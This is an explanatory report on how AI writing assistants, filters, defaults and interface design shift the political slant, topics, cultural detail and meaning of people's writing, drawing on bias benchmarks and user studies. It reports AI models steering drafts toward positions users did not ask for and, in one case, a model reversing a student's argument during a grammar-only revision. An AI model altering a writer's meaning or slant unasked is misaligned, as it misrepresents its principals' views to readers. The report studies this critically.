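The first guideline made neutral claims more common, and the fourth made them less common. Adding the third guideline to the other three increased pro-life claims and reduced both pro-choice and neutral ones. It raised the support bias by 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.28) and was the only guideline that significantly increased both bias measures. Without it, neither bias was statistically distinguishable from zero.

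The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Perhaps Grok had learned from its training text to treat the pro-choice position as mainstream, so the guideline led it to challenge that position. The audit did not test this explanation. If it is right, the same guideline could push a model the other way on a subject where it has learned to treat the conservative view as mainstream.

The experiment also doesn't show which words in the guideline mattered. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) attribute the imbalance to the phrase about challenging mainstream narratives. But the researchers removed the whole sentence, which also included "based", internet slang for being unafraid to voice unpopular opinions. Either the phrase or the word could be responsible, or both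 together.

The study was also limited because the posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, a single model judged the claims, and the researchers recreated the feature through xAI's programming interface instead of using it on X. The comparison between prompts is still stronger evidence of a cause than the correlation between corpora and models, because the researchers changed only the prompt and the output changed. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted that result.

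### Product filters

Filters can screen the request before it reaches the model, or the candidate suggestions the model produces. Developers add some filters to hide a leaning that they found but could not remove.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Google had stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns such as "him" and "her". A Google researcher had typed that he was meeting an investor the following week, and the program had suggested a question that referred to the investor as "him". The engineers tried other remedies before blocking the pronouns.

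In this case, the association between investors and men came from the corpus, choosing the most likely word made it appear regularly in suggestions, and the filter then blocked those suggestions. The association remains in the model, and the filter also blocks correct suggestions, such as "her" in an email about the writer's sister. The engineers evidently considered a missing pronoun less harmful than a wrong one, which is a value judgement that most users would probably accept.

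A filter can change which model answers. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In the programming tool Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so someone comparing the two models' habits could easily have attributed an answer to the wrong one.

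### Tests of political slant

Tests on finished models measure the combined effect of training, tuning and any instructions the model has been given. IssueBench is the most relevant of these tests to writing assistance because it is based on requests that people really make. Röttger and colleagues took phrases such as "write a blog about" from users' conversations with chatbots and combined them with 212 political issues. They sent the requests to eight models from late 2024, using 1,000 phrasings for each issue, and had another model rate each response on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical.

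The models' texts usually took a side even when the request did not. On 180 of the 212 issues, at least half of the texts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took the same stance. That stance was neutral on 69 of these issues and favourable or critical on 111. Some of this consistency is welcome, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. But the texts also regularly argued for gender-inclusive language and for cutting carbon emissions, on which American voters disagree.

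Röttger and colleagues could compare the models' positions with those of Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, using voters' answers on iSideWith.com, a political quiz website. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 issues and more extreme than either party's voters on 10. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, while every model clearly opposed it. The voters chose to take the quiz, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

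These tests may understate the slant of some products. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, which keeps a minority of texts that take the other side. A program that always showed the most likely continuation might show fewer of them, as in the roads and buses example.

The companies' own tests cover somewhat newer models and came out at a politically sensitive time. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI".

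OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
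- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst average was 0.138. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political responses are biased. Even 0.01% would be about 260,000 responses a day at the mid-2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day.

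Anthropic's test uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A model does well if it answers both with the same depth, effort and quality of evidence. On 1,350 pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of two other recent Claude models.

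One objection is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked a subsample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's verdict 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. So Llama's low score depends partly on whether evading a request counts as bias.

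Anthropic also tested the models under unequal conditions, running Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic itself reports that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so the small gaps at the top of the ranking mean little.

A model can score well on paired requests and still show a strong leaning on IssueBench. It could write equally good essays for and against gun control when asked for each, yet produce posts that favour gun control whenever a user asks only for "a post about gun control". The paired test would miss this leaning, which matters a great deal to someone who accepts the first draft. A model's stated opinions also don't reliably predict how it changes other people's text. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion a model expressed and the direction in which it moved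 the posts it edited.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, question whether a model has a single political position to measure. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics and varied the wording, for instance replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". Such substitutions alone reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The models also tended to move towards liberal or conservative positions when the user's biography included the corresponding word.

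Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested answers to questions, not suggestions in a draft. But an assistant that completes or rewrites a draft has to work from the many such cues in it. If the same tendency carries over, a resident who writes "illegal immigrants" and a neighbour who writes "undocumented migrants" could get suggestions that lean in opposite directions, and a test that averaged the two would find no slant.

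## How do defaults and interface design steer a writer?

A model's leaning affects a letter only if the writer accepts the model's suggestions. Whether she does depends partly on the interface: when suggestions appear, how long they are, how many she sees, and what she has to do to refuse one. Psychologists and economists were studying these questions in pension forms and organ-donor registers long before writing assistants raised them.

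### Why people stay with a default

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared organ donor registration in European countries. Some countries count people as donors only if they register, while others count everyone who has not objected. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that donor registrations were nearly 60 percentage points higher in the countries that presume consent.

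Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an experiment. They asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state, and varied whether the state made people donors by default. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% agreed to be donors when donation was the default and only 42% when it was not. Changing the answer took one click, so physical effort can hardly explain the gap. When people had to choose without any default, 79% agreed. So the donation default changed few people's choices, while the opposite default apparently led many people who would otherwise have agreed to remain non-donors.

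In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) give three reasons people might stay with a default. Staying with it saves effort. The default can also look like a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, which they call endorsement. Finally, in what they call endowment, people may treat the default as the status quo and judge the alternatives against it, so that what they would lose by switching weighs more than what they would gain.

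All three could affect a writer. Pressing Tab is less work than composing a clause. A fluent suggestion inside Gmail or Word can look like advice on how such emails ought to sound. And after the "Polish" button softens the tenant's complaint and removes her deadline, putting it back may feel like adding a threat to a courteous letter, even though it was in her own draft.

A default can also change what people sign without changing what happens later. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent brought a modest rise in actual donations, but *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) reports no such rise. The Max Planck Society's statement about that study, *Organ donation*, stresses the role of relatives in the final decision. Nobody else has to agree to an email, so the landlord reads the sentence the writer accepted unless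 she edits it again.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Defaults clearly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two.

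To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger effort, endorsement and endowment. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested a recommendation (endorsement) or the status quo (endowment). Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much, although real policies do. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

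Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 450 effects of all kinds of nudges and found an average of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was 0.62. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate such averages.

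Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their correction reduced the estimated average effect of nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults and other changes to how options are arranged, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for this category undecided.

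Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), a group that included Goldstein, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They titled their reply *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* but made an exception for defaults, citing the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. That meta-analysis's own check for publication bias had suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues had warned that one of their tests was unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did. The case for exempting defaults is therefore reasonable but not secure.

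The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different nudges is meaningless, with or without correction. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation mattered. They had already noted that some nudges might work even where the average effect was zero.

The near-zero averages are still disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that they depend on an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since few published effects are negative, the models have to infer many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. If most nudges do a little and a few do a lot, the true average is above zero, and the data alone can't show which assumption is right. Replication Index also calculates that the average among positive effects is still 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model, but this is a weak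 defence because an average of positive numbers is always positive. Its estimate that about 72% of the significant positive results would hold up in an exact repetition is more informative.

Results also differ by subject. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) found an average effect near zero after correcting for publication bias, though nudges were among the few types of intervention that still had some effect.

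The 27-point effect from studies of pension plans and donor cards can't be assumed to hold for Gmail, because those studies mostly concern a single decision, whereas a writer may see dozens of suggestions in one email. The studies give good reason to expect that how options are presented matters, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on writing.

### What counts as a default in a writing assistant

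Whether suggestions appear at all is literally a default setting. If a company turns them on, everyone who never opens the settings will see them, and companies may have business reasons for wanting that.

Writers technically opt in each time they accept an inline suggestion, but they are in the middle of a sentence, and pressing Tab is the easiest way to finish it. One participant interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

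A rewrite that replaces the draft is closer to presumed consent, because the writer sends the new version unless they change it.

Other design decisions can make acceptance more or less likely:

| Design decision | Possible arrangements | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At once, after a pause, or on request | An early suggestion arrives before the writer has settled on her own words |
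| Number | One completion or a list | A single one looks like the way forward, while a list takes longer to read |
| Length | A few words, a sentence or a paragraph | Longer text saves more typing and brings in more content |
| Placement | At the cursor or in a sidebar | Text at the cursor is harder to ignore |
| Tone presets | Buttons for some tones and not others | Writers choose among the tones on offer |

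### A simple rule for accepting suggestions

A small model shows how these decisions interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. Suppose a writer accepts a suggestion when

effort saved > misfit

The effort saved is the time, in seconds, that the writer gains by accepting the suggestion instead of writing her own words. The misfit is how many seconds she would be willing to spend to say what she meant instead.

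A tenant has typed "Please repair the heating" and intends to add "by Friday, or I will report the matter to the council". The assistant suggests "at your earliest convenience". Typing her own ending would take 14 seconds and pressing Tab would take one, so accepting the suggestion saves 13. She prefers her own ending but would spend only ten extra seconds to have it, so she accepts the suggestion and loses the deadline she wanted. If the deadline had been worth a minute to her, she would have typed it.

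Under this rule, she accepts text that is nearly right and rejects only text that is badly wrong. Suppose she sees ten suggestions while writing the letter. Each would save her 13 seconds, and their misfits are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 seconds. She accepts the six with misfits of 12 seconds or less. They save her 78 seconds and their misfits total 42, so by her own accounting she is better off.

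That accounting leaves out how the six misfits combine. They may roughly cancel out if they change the letter in different ways, but if all six make it milder, it may lose its force altogether. She might have spent several minutes preventing that, but she never gets to make that choice, because she decides on one phrase at a time and never sees the letter she would have written alone.

Small changes in the writer's situation affect how many suggestions she accepts, even if the model's output stays the same. If she types half as fast on a phone, each ending takes her 28 seconds to write herself, so accepting a suggestion saves 27 seconds and she accepts all ten. She also accepts all ten at her desk if she hasn't decided how to end each sentence and would need ten seconds to think, because each acceptance then saves 23 seconds. An undecided writer may also feel less misfit, because she has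 no words of her own to compare with the suggestion.

When a rewrite is already in place, however, the writer changes it back only if the misfit is greater than the effort of repairing it.

The rule considers only effort, although endorsement and endowment predicted the strength of default effects better in the meta-analysis of defaults. A writer who takes a polished phrase as expert advice may come to think that her own version was worse, and so see less misfit between the phrase and what she wanted to say. The rule also ignores the time spent reading suggestions, because she has already spent it when she decides. A writer could therefore make a sensible decision every time and still save very little time.

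### What happens while people write

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues studied these decisions by asking 19 people from the United States and Britain to write a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page designed to look like a Reddit discussion. Each person had an opinionated assistant, which the researchers had deliberately set to either praise or criticise social media. Its suggested completions appeared at the cursor after a pause of about two seconds.

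Immediately after the session, each participant watched a replay that showed the text, the cursor and the suggestions as they had appeared. The interviewer stopped the replay at important moments and asked what the participant had been thinking. This method relies less on memory than an ordinary interview, though people can still invent reasons for what they did.

Bhat and colleagues use these accounts to describe three stages, the first of which they call attention capture. Participants were searching their own experience, for instance for friends they had made during the pandemic, when a suggested sentence appeared and they started to read it. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing." This participant began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

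In the next stage, agreement-governed inclusion, participants decided whether to keep the text. Many applied a low standard, accepting text they broadly agreed with or that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another endorsed suggestions only because they were fluent. This participant thought the sentences sounded like the work of somebody who had researched the subject, and after about four of them began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

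Finally, in post-hoc personalisation, participants shortened the text, swapped "however" for "but", or added an example from their lives, usually keeping the underlying idea. Suggestions could also influence people who rejected them. Two participants who disliked an assistant's opinion wrote counterarguments, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

Most participants still felt in control. One denied being influenced because they had turned down some suggestions. Another noticed drifting away from a neutral position and was comfortable with it. Participants could reject any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. It is a separate question whether such a session also produces an attitude shift, a change in the opinion the writer reports afterwards.

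### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

Bhat and colleagues couldn't tell from nineteen interviews how common these habits are, so they analysed logs from the 2023 experiment on opinionated assistants, which used the same topic. After removing incomplete and extreme records, they had 1,291 sessions: 462 without an assistant, 423 with a positive one and 406 with a critical one.

Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, on average, but finished the essay only about 7.5% sooner, in 248 to 250 seconds against 269 for those writing alone. Most of the time they saved on typing went to reading suggestions, which were on their screens for around 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the people writing alone and found that they would have been on screen for 72 seconds. They take the difference, roughly 40 seconds, as the minimum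 time participants spent judging the assistant's text.

The researchers then used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as global connectivity, loneliness and misinformation. Users wrote most about the topics their assistant suggested most. "Addiction and distraction", for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' final text. Across the topics and the two assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the essays.

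Some of this match is automatic, because accepted suggestions become part of the essay. But the suggestions still accounted for 51% of the variation in the words that participants typed themselves. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it in the essay, about two of which were the participant's own. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by about four, and the odds of writing about it in one's own words by 1.65.

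These figures don't prove that the suggestions caused the writing. An assistant continues what the writer has begun, so somebody who types about cyberbullying will get more suggestions about cyberbullying. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal". The comparison between groups is stronger evidence of influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness than people writing alone, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. The participants' own interests are unlikely to explain that pattern, because the researchers decided which assistant each person had.

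The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The assistant ran on a GPT-3-based model, far older than those in current products. A better model might fit the writer's intentions more closely, which could mean fewer changes of topic, or more text accepted without scrutiny. Bhat and colleagues also deliberately made the assistant opinionated, an extreme case chosen to make the process visible, and they warn that the effects may be subtler in ordinary products. Any suggestion takes time to read and judge, but consistently steering people towards writing about addiction or global connectivity requires a model that favours those topics.

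### One suggestion or six

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people each write emails with no suggestions and with lists of one, three and six suggestions. The suggestions came from GPT-2, an early language model, which they had trained further on about 236,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The list appeared a quarter of a second after the last key press.

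When the list offered more suggestions, people accepted more of them and edited them less, but took longer to write. The acceptance rule may explain this, since the best of six phrases is likely to fit better than a single phrase would, but the writer has to read all six to find it. Non-native speakers of English benefited more from longer lists, perhaps because they find it harder to come up with a phrase than to recognise one.

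A longer list gave the writer more options, but not necessarily more varied ones. The program displayed the six most probable continuations in order and, unlike Smart Reply, had no step to make them differ in meaning. They could all be versions of "at your earliest convenience", none of which would give the tenant a deadline. Pressing Tab accepted the top one.

In an earlier pilot with 30 people, participants accepted a suggestion from only about 15% of the lists they saw, but around 30% of the words in their emails came from suggestions. After the first email, the typical participant agreed both that they were the author and that the suggestions had led them to use words they would not have used on their own. People can evidently notice an influence on their wording and still regard the text as theirs.

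### A sentence or a paragraph

The length of a suggestion changes how people interpret it. Buschek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kenneth Arnold and others in which people wrote restaurant reviews on a phone. Participants treated single suggested words as predictions of what they were about to type, and phrases as ideas about what to say.

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 participants wrote argumentative pieces under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. They shared their screens in supervised video sessions so the researchers could check that nobody was getting other help.

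Sentence suggestions did not significantly improve writing quality or the number of words written per minute. Paragraph suggestions improved both, especially for people who did not write regularly or were less comfortable with technology. Dhillon and colleagues think single sentences interrupted people too often for too little benefit, which fits the small time savings in *Reactive Writers*.

Despite these gains, participants felt somewhat less satisfied and less that the text was theirs when they used the assistant. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), which reviews this research, the sense of ownership fell further with paragraphs, the most useful form of assistance, than with sentences. A paragraph also contains several claims that the writer accepts or rejects together. Under the acceptance rule, she can end up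 accepting a sentence she would have refused on its own because the paragraph as a whole offers a large saving.

Suggestion length can also affect how much people write. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) reports a phone experiment in which people wrote longer texts with AI, which suggested eight to twelve words at a time. Earlier research on image captions had found that suggestions made texts shorter. The paper argues that the final length depends on the kind of text and the length of the accepted suggestions. People who chose from a list still saw themselves as the authors. They realised that the suggestions had changed their wording, but did not realise how much the AI's share of the text might matter to authorship.

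### Placement and tone

How text gets into the draft also matters. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* cites an experiment in which writers felt more ownership when they worked the AI's suggestions into the text by hand than when the program inserted them. Copying from a sidebar takes more work than pressing Tab, so by the acceptance rule writers should accept fewer suggestions that don't quite match what they mean. Bhat and colleagues recommend sidebars for suggestions that might change a writer's topic or opinion, but they tested only suggestions shown at the cursor, so their recommendation remains a hypothesis.

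Writers' feeling of ownership is also an unreliable guide to how much an assistant influenced them. Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in control even though their essays followed the assistant's topics. A design might make people feel more like authors by giving them more of the work, or just by making the assistant's contribution harder to notice.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) compared writing without AI, with a plain assistant, and with an assistant that had a style setting. The plain assistant increased the share of AI text in the result by about 31 percentage points and the one with a style setting by about 28, so the setting made little difference to how much AI text people used. People made fewer edits with either assistant.

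Personalising the assistant slightly increased the share of AI text, by about another five points, but did not reliably improve quality or satisfaction or meaningfully change the number of edits. When the assistant sounds like the tenant, she has less reason to reject a sentence as something she would never say, so she may be less likely to notice that it leaves out her deadline.

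## Does assistance change the wording and meaning of a text?

An assistant changes a text's wording whenever a writer accepts a phrase she would not have typed. A change of meaning is harder to prove because nobody can see what she would have written without help. Researchers therefore compare writing done with and without an assistant, or compare a draft with a model's version of it. They have found changes beyond style with both methods, though some of the best-known results are weaker than they first appear.

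### Predictive keyboards and suggested replies

Early evidence comes from phone keyboards that suggest one word at a time. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each. For four captions the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for four it showed them only when its model was confident. The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so they could compare the three keyboards fairly.

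Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 when suggestions were always visible. The drop came from unpredictable words, which fell from 6.7 to 5.6 per caption. People tended to write "man" where they might otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". Arnold and colleagues think suggestions may also lead people to skip words. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and tap it, leaving out "green". This could have happened at least once in 69% of the captions that people wrote without suggestions.

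The keyboard's suggestions also helped people avoid typing errors. Of the 124 captions with uncorrected errors, 73 came from the version without suggestions. The effect on content was small, about one word per caption, and the keyboard's model was trained on image captions, so Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards have the same effect. But the result shows that a tool can make writing blander just by offering the most likely words, even when no opinion is involved.

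In an earlier study, *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, the same team found that suggested phrases could influence how positive a review was (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018). The study had no group writing without suggestions, so it could show that one kind of suggestion led to different reviews from another, but not how much either kind changed what people would have written alone.

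Hohenstein and others, whom Abdulhai and colleagues cite, found in experiments that AI-suggested replies also changed the emotional tone of people's messages and how the two partners in a conversation saw each other.

### Indian writers and Western suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether inline suggestions affect people from different countries differently. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

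The researchers did not tell the model to sound American, and it adapted once a text had mentioned something Indian. But the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up choosing the first public figure it suggested.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the essays using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when neither writer had suggestions and 0.54 when both did. A simple program trained to guess the writer's country from the embedding was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the leave emails, which hardly mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been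 right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions.

These figures show that the two groups' essays became more alike, but not which group's writing changed. Both may have moved towards the model's own style, and the Americans' essays did become more like one another. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays written with suggestions in one country to essays written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. The larger shift in Indian essays is consistent with the claim in the paper's title, but both effects are small. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations, although all the pairs come from 118 people, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

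Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence. A grammar checker flagged fewer errors when writers had suggestions, but the reduction was similar in both groups and was not statistically significant for the Indian writers.

The essays themselves illustrate the change. One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, bursting crackers and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and "happiness and warmth", phrases that would suit almost any holiday. An unassisted essay on biryani named the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so some of the contrast may come from the writers.

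There is less evidence that suggestions changed which foods or festivals people chose. Indian participants chose sushi in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. The share who wrote about Christmas barely differed, at three of 24 without suggestions and five of 36 with them.

The assistant also may not have served both groups equally well. Suggestions sped up writing by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but Indians took more of their text from the model (53% against 42%), modified suggestions in more of their tasks, and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

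### A trial on money and happiness

A chat assistant can supply an entire argument, so it has more room to change what a text claims. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a chat assistant running GPT-4o-mini, used however the participants liked.

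The researchers classed 27 of the 55 people as heavy users and 28 as light users. The light users generated less than 40% of their text with the assistant and often asked it only for information or criticism. Twelve of them refused to generate any of their essay.

Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for the proposition, against it or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

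Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result. They also reported struggling as much with the writing. Light users' ratings were similar to the control group's, as were the embeddings of their essays.

Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have produced a neutral essay anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays fail to convey users' actual opinions, but their opening questionnaire covered AI and writing habits, not money, so they had no record of users' earlier opinions to compare with the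 essays.

The randomised comparison would be between all 55 people with access and all 45 without it. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the 55 together would have written about 34% more neutral essays (27/55 of 68.9%). With 100 participants, an effect of that size could easily be due to chance. Even the evidence for the heavy-use result is not overwhelming, and the paper reports its *p*-value as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another.

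Using a model to judge stance adds some uncertainty, because many essays on this question are hard to classify. One person in the control group argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food and medicine but not when it feeds insecurity. A reader could reasonably call that essay favourable or neutral, and how hedged the prose sounded may have influenced GPT-4o's classification.

Light use could also influence an essay. One light user pasted in a draft, asked for help with clarity, and used the model's new first two sentences word for word in the final essay. The draft had said that money "is not needed for happiness", while the final version made the weaker claim that it "is not strictly necessary". The writer may well have thought this an improvement.

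### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by starting with finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces about self-driving cars, received feedback from a human expert and revised them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

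The students' revisions moved their essays slightly and in different directions, as measured by embeddings. All three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a scale where zero means that two versions use the same words equally often, the students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision.

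In those general revisions, the models made the essays less personal and more emphatic. They cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives. They also increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students typically changed each kind by less than 5%.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The reason now supported the opposite conclusion.

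The models asked to correct only grammar had also received the expert's feedback on claims, evidence and reasoning. The paper's appendix reports the same test without that feedback, and the average shift in the embeddings falls from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. About two-thirds of the change in these "grammar-only" edits therefore seems to have come from the feedback, which a person asking for corrections to a draft would not normally supply.

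The "minimal edits" condition is also misleading. The paper describes it as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," so a model that rewrote the essay was following its instructions.

The students' own revisions are also a demanding standard of comparison. People revising their own work know what they meant, and they may be attached to their sentences or reluctant to do much more work. A human copy editor given a stranger's draft and the same feedback might have changed more than the student did. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that copy editors are supposed to preserve the author's voice, but their study did not test any.

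Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so a formal paraphrase with the same claims would register as a shift. The reversed sentence about perks and cons is better evidence of changed meaning than the averages. Abdulhai and colleagues say models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a rate.

They looked for similar effects outside the laboratory in peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They took about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed by a detection program as human and one classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7%, not the full point stated in the paper's abstract. The AI-generated reviews also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and scalability. Because both sets of reviews covered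 the same papers, differences between papers can't explain these results, but differences between reviewers might. Reviewers who let a model write for them may already have been more lenient or in more of a hurry.

### What readers think the writer believes

A larger experiment used human judges and compared what each participant wrote alone with what they produced with AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults each respond to three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the finished paragraph, and participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

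Participants changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated both versions without knowing which was which. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem:

| How the writer came across | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
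| Angry | −3.7 |

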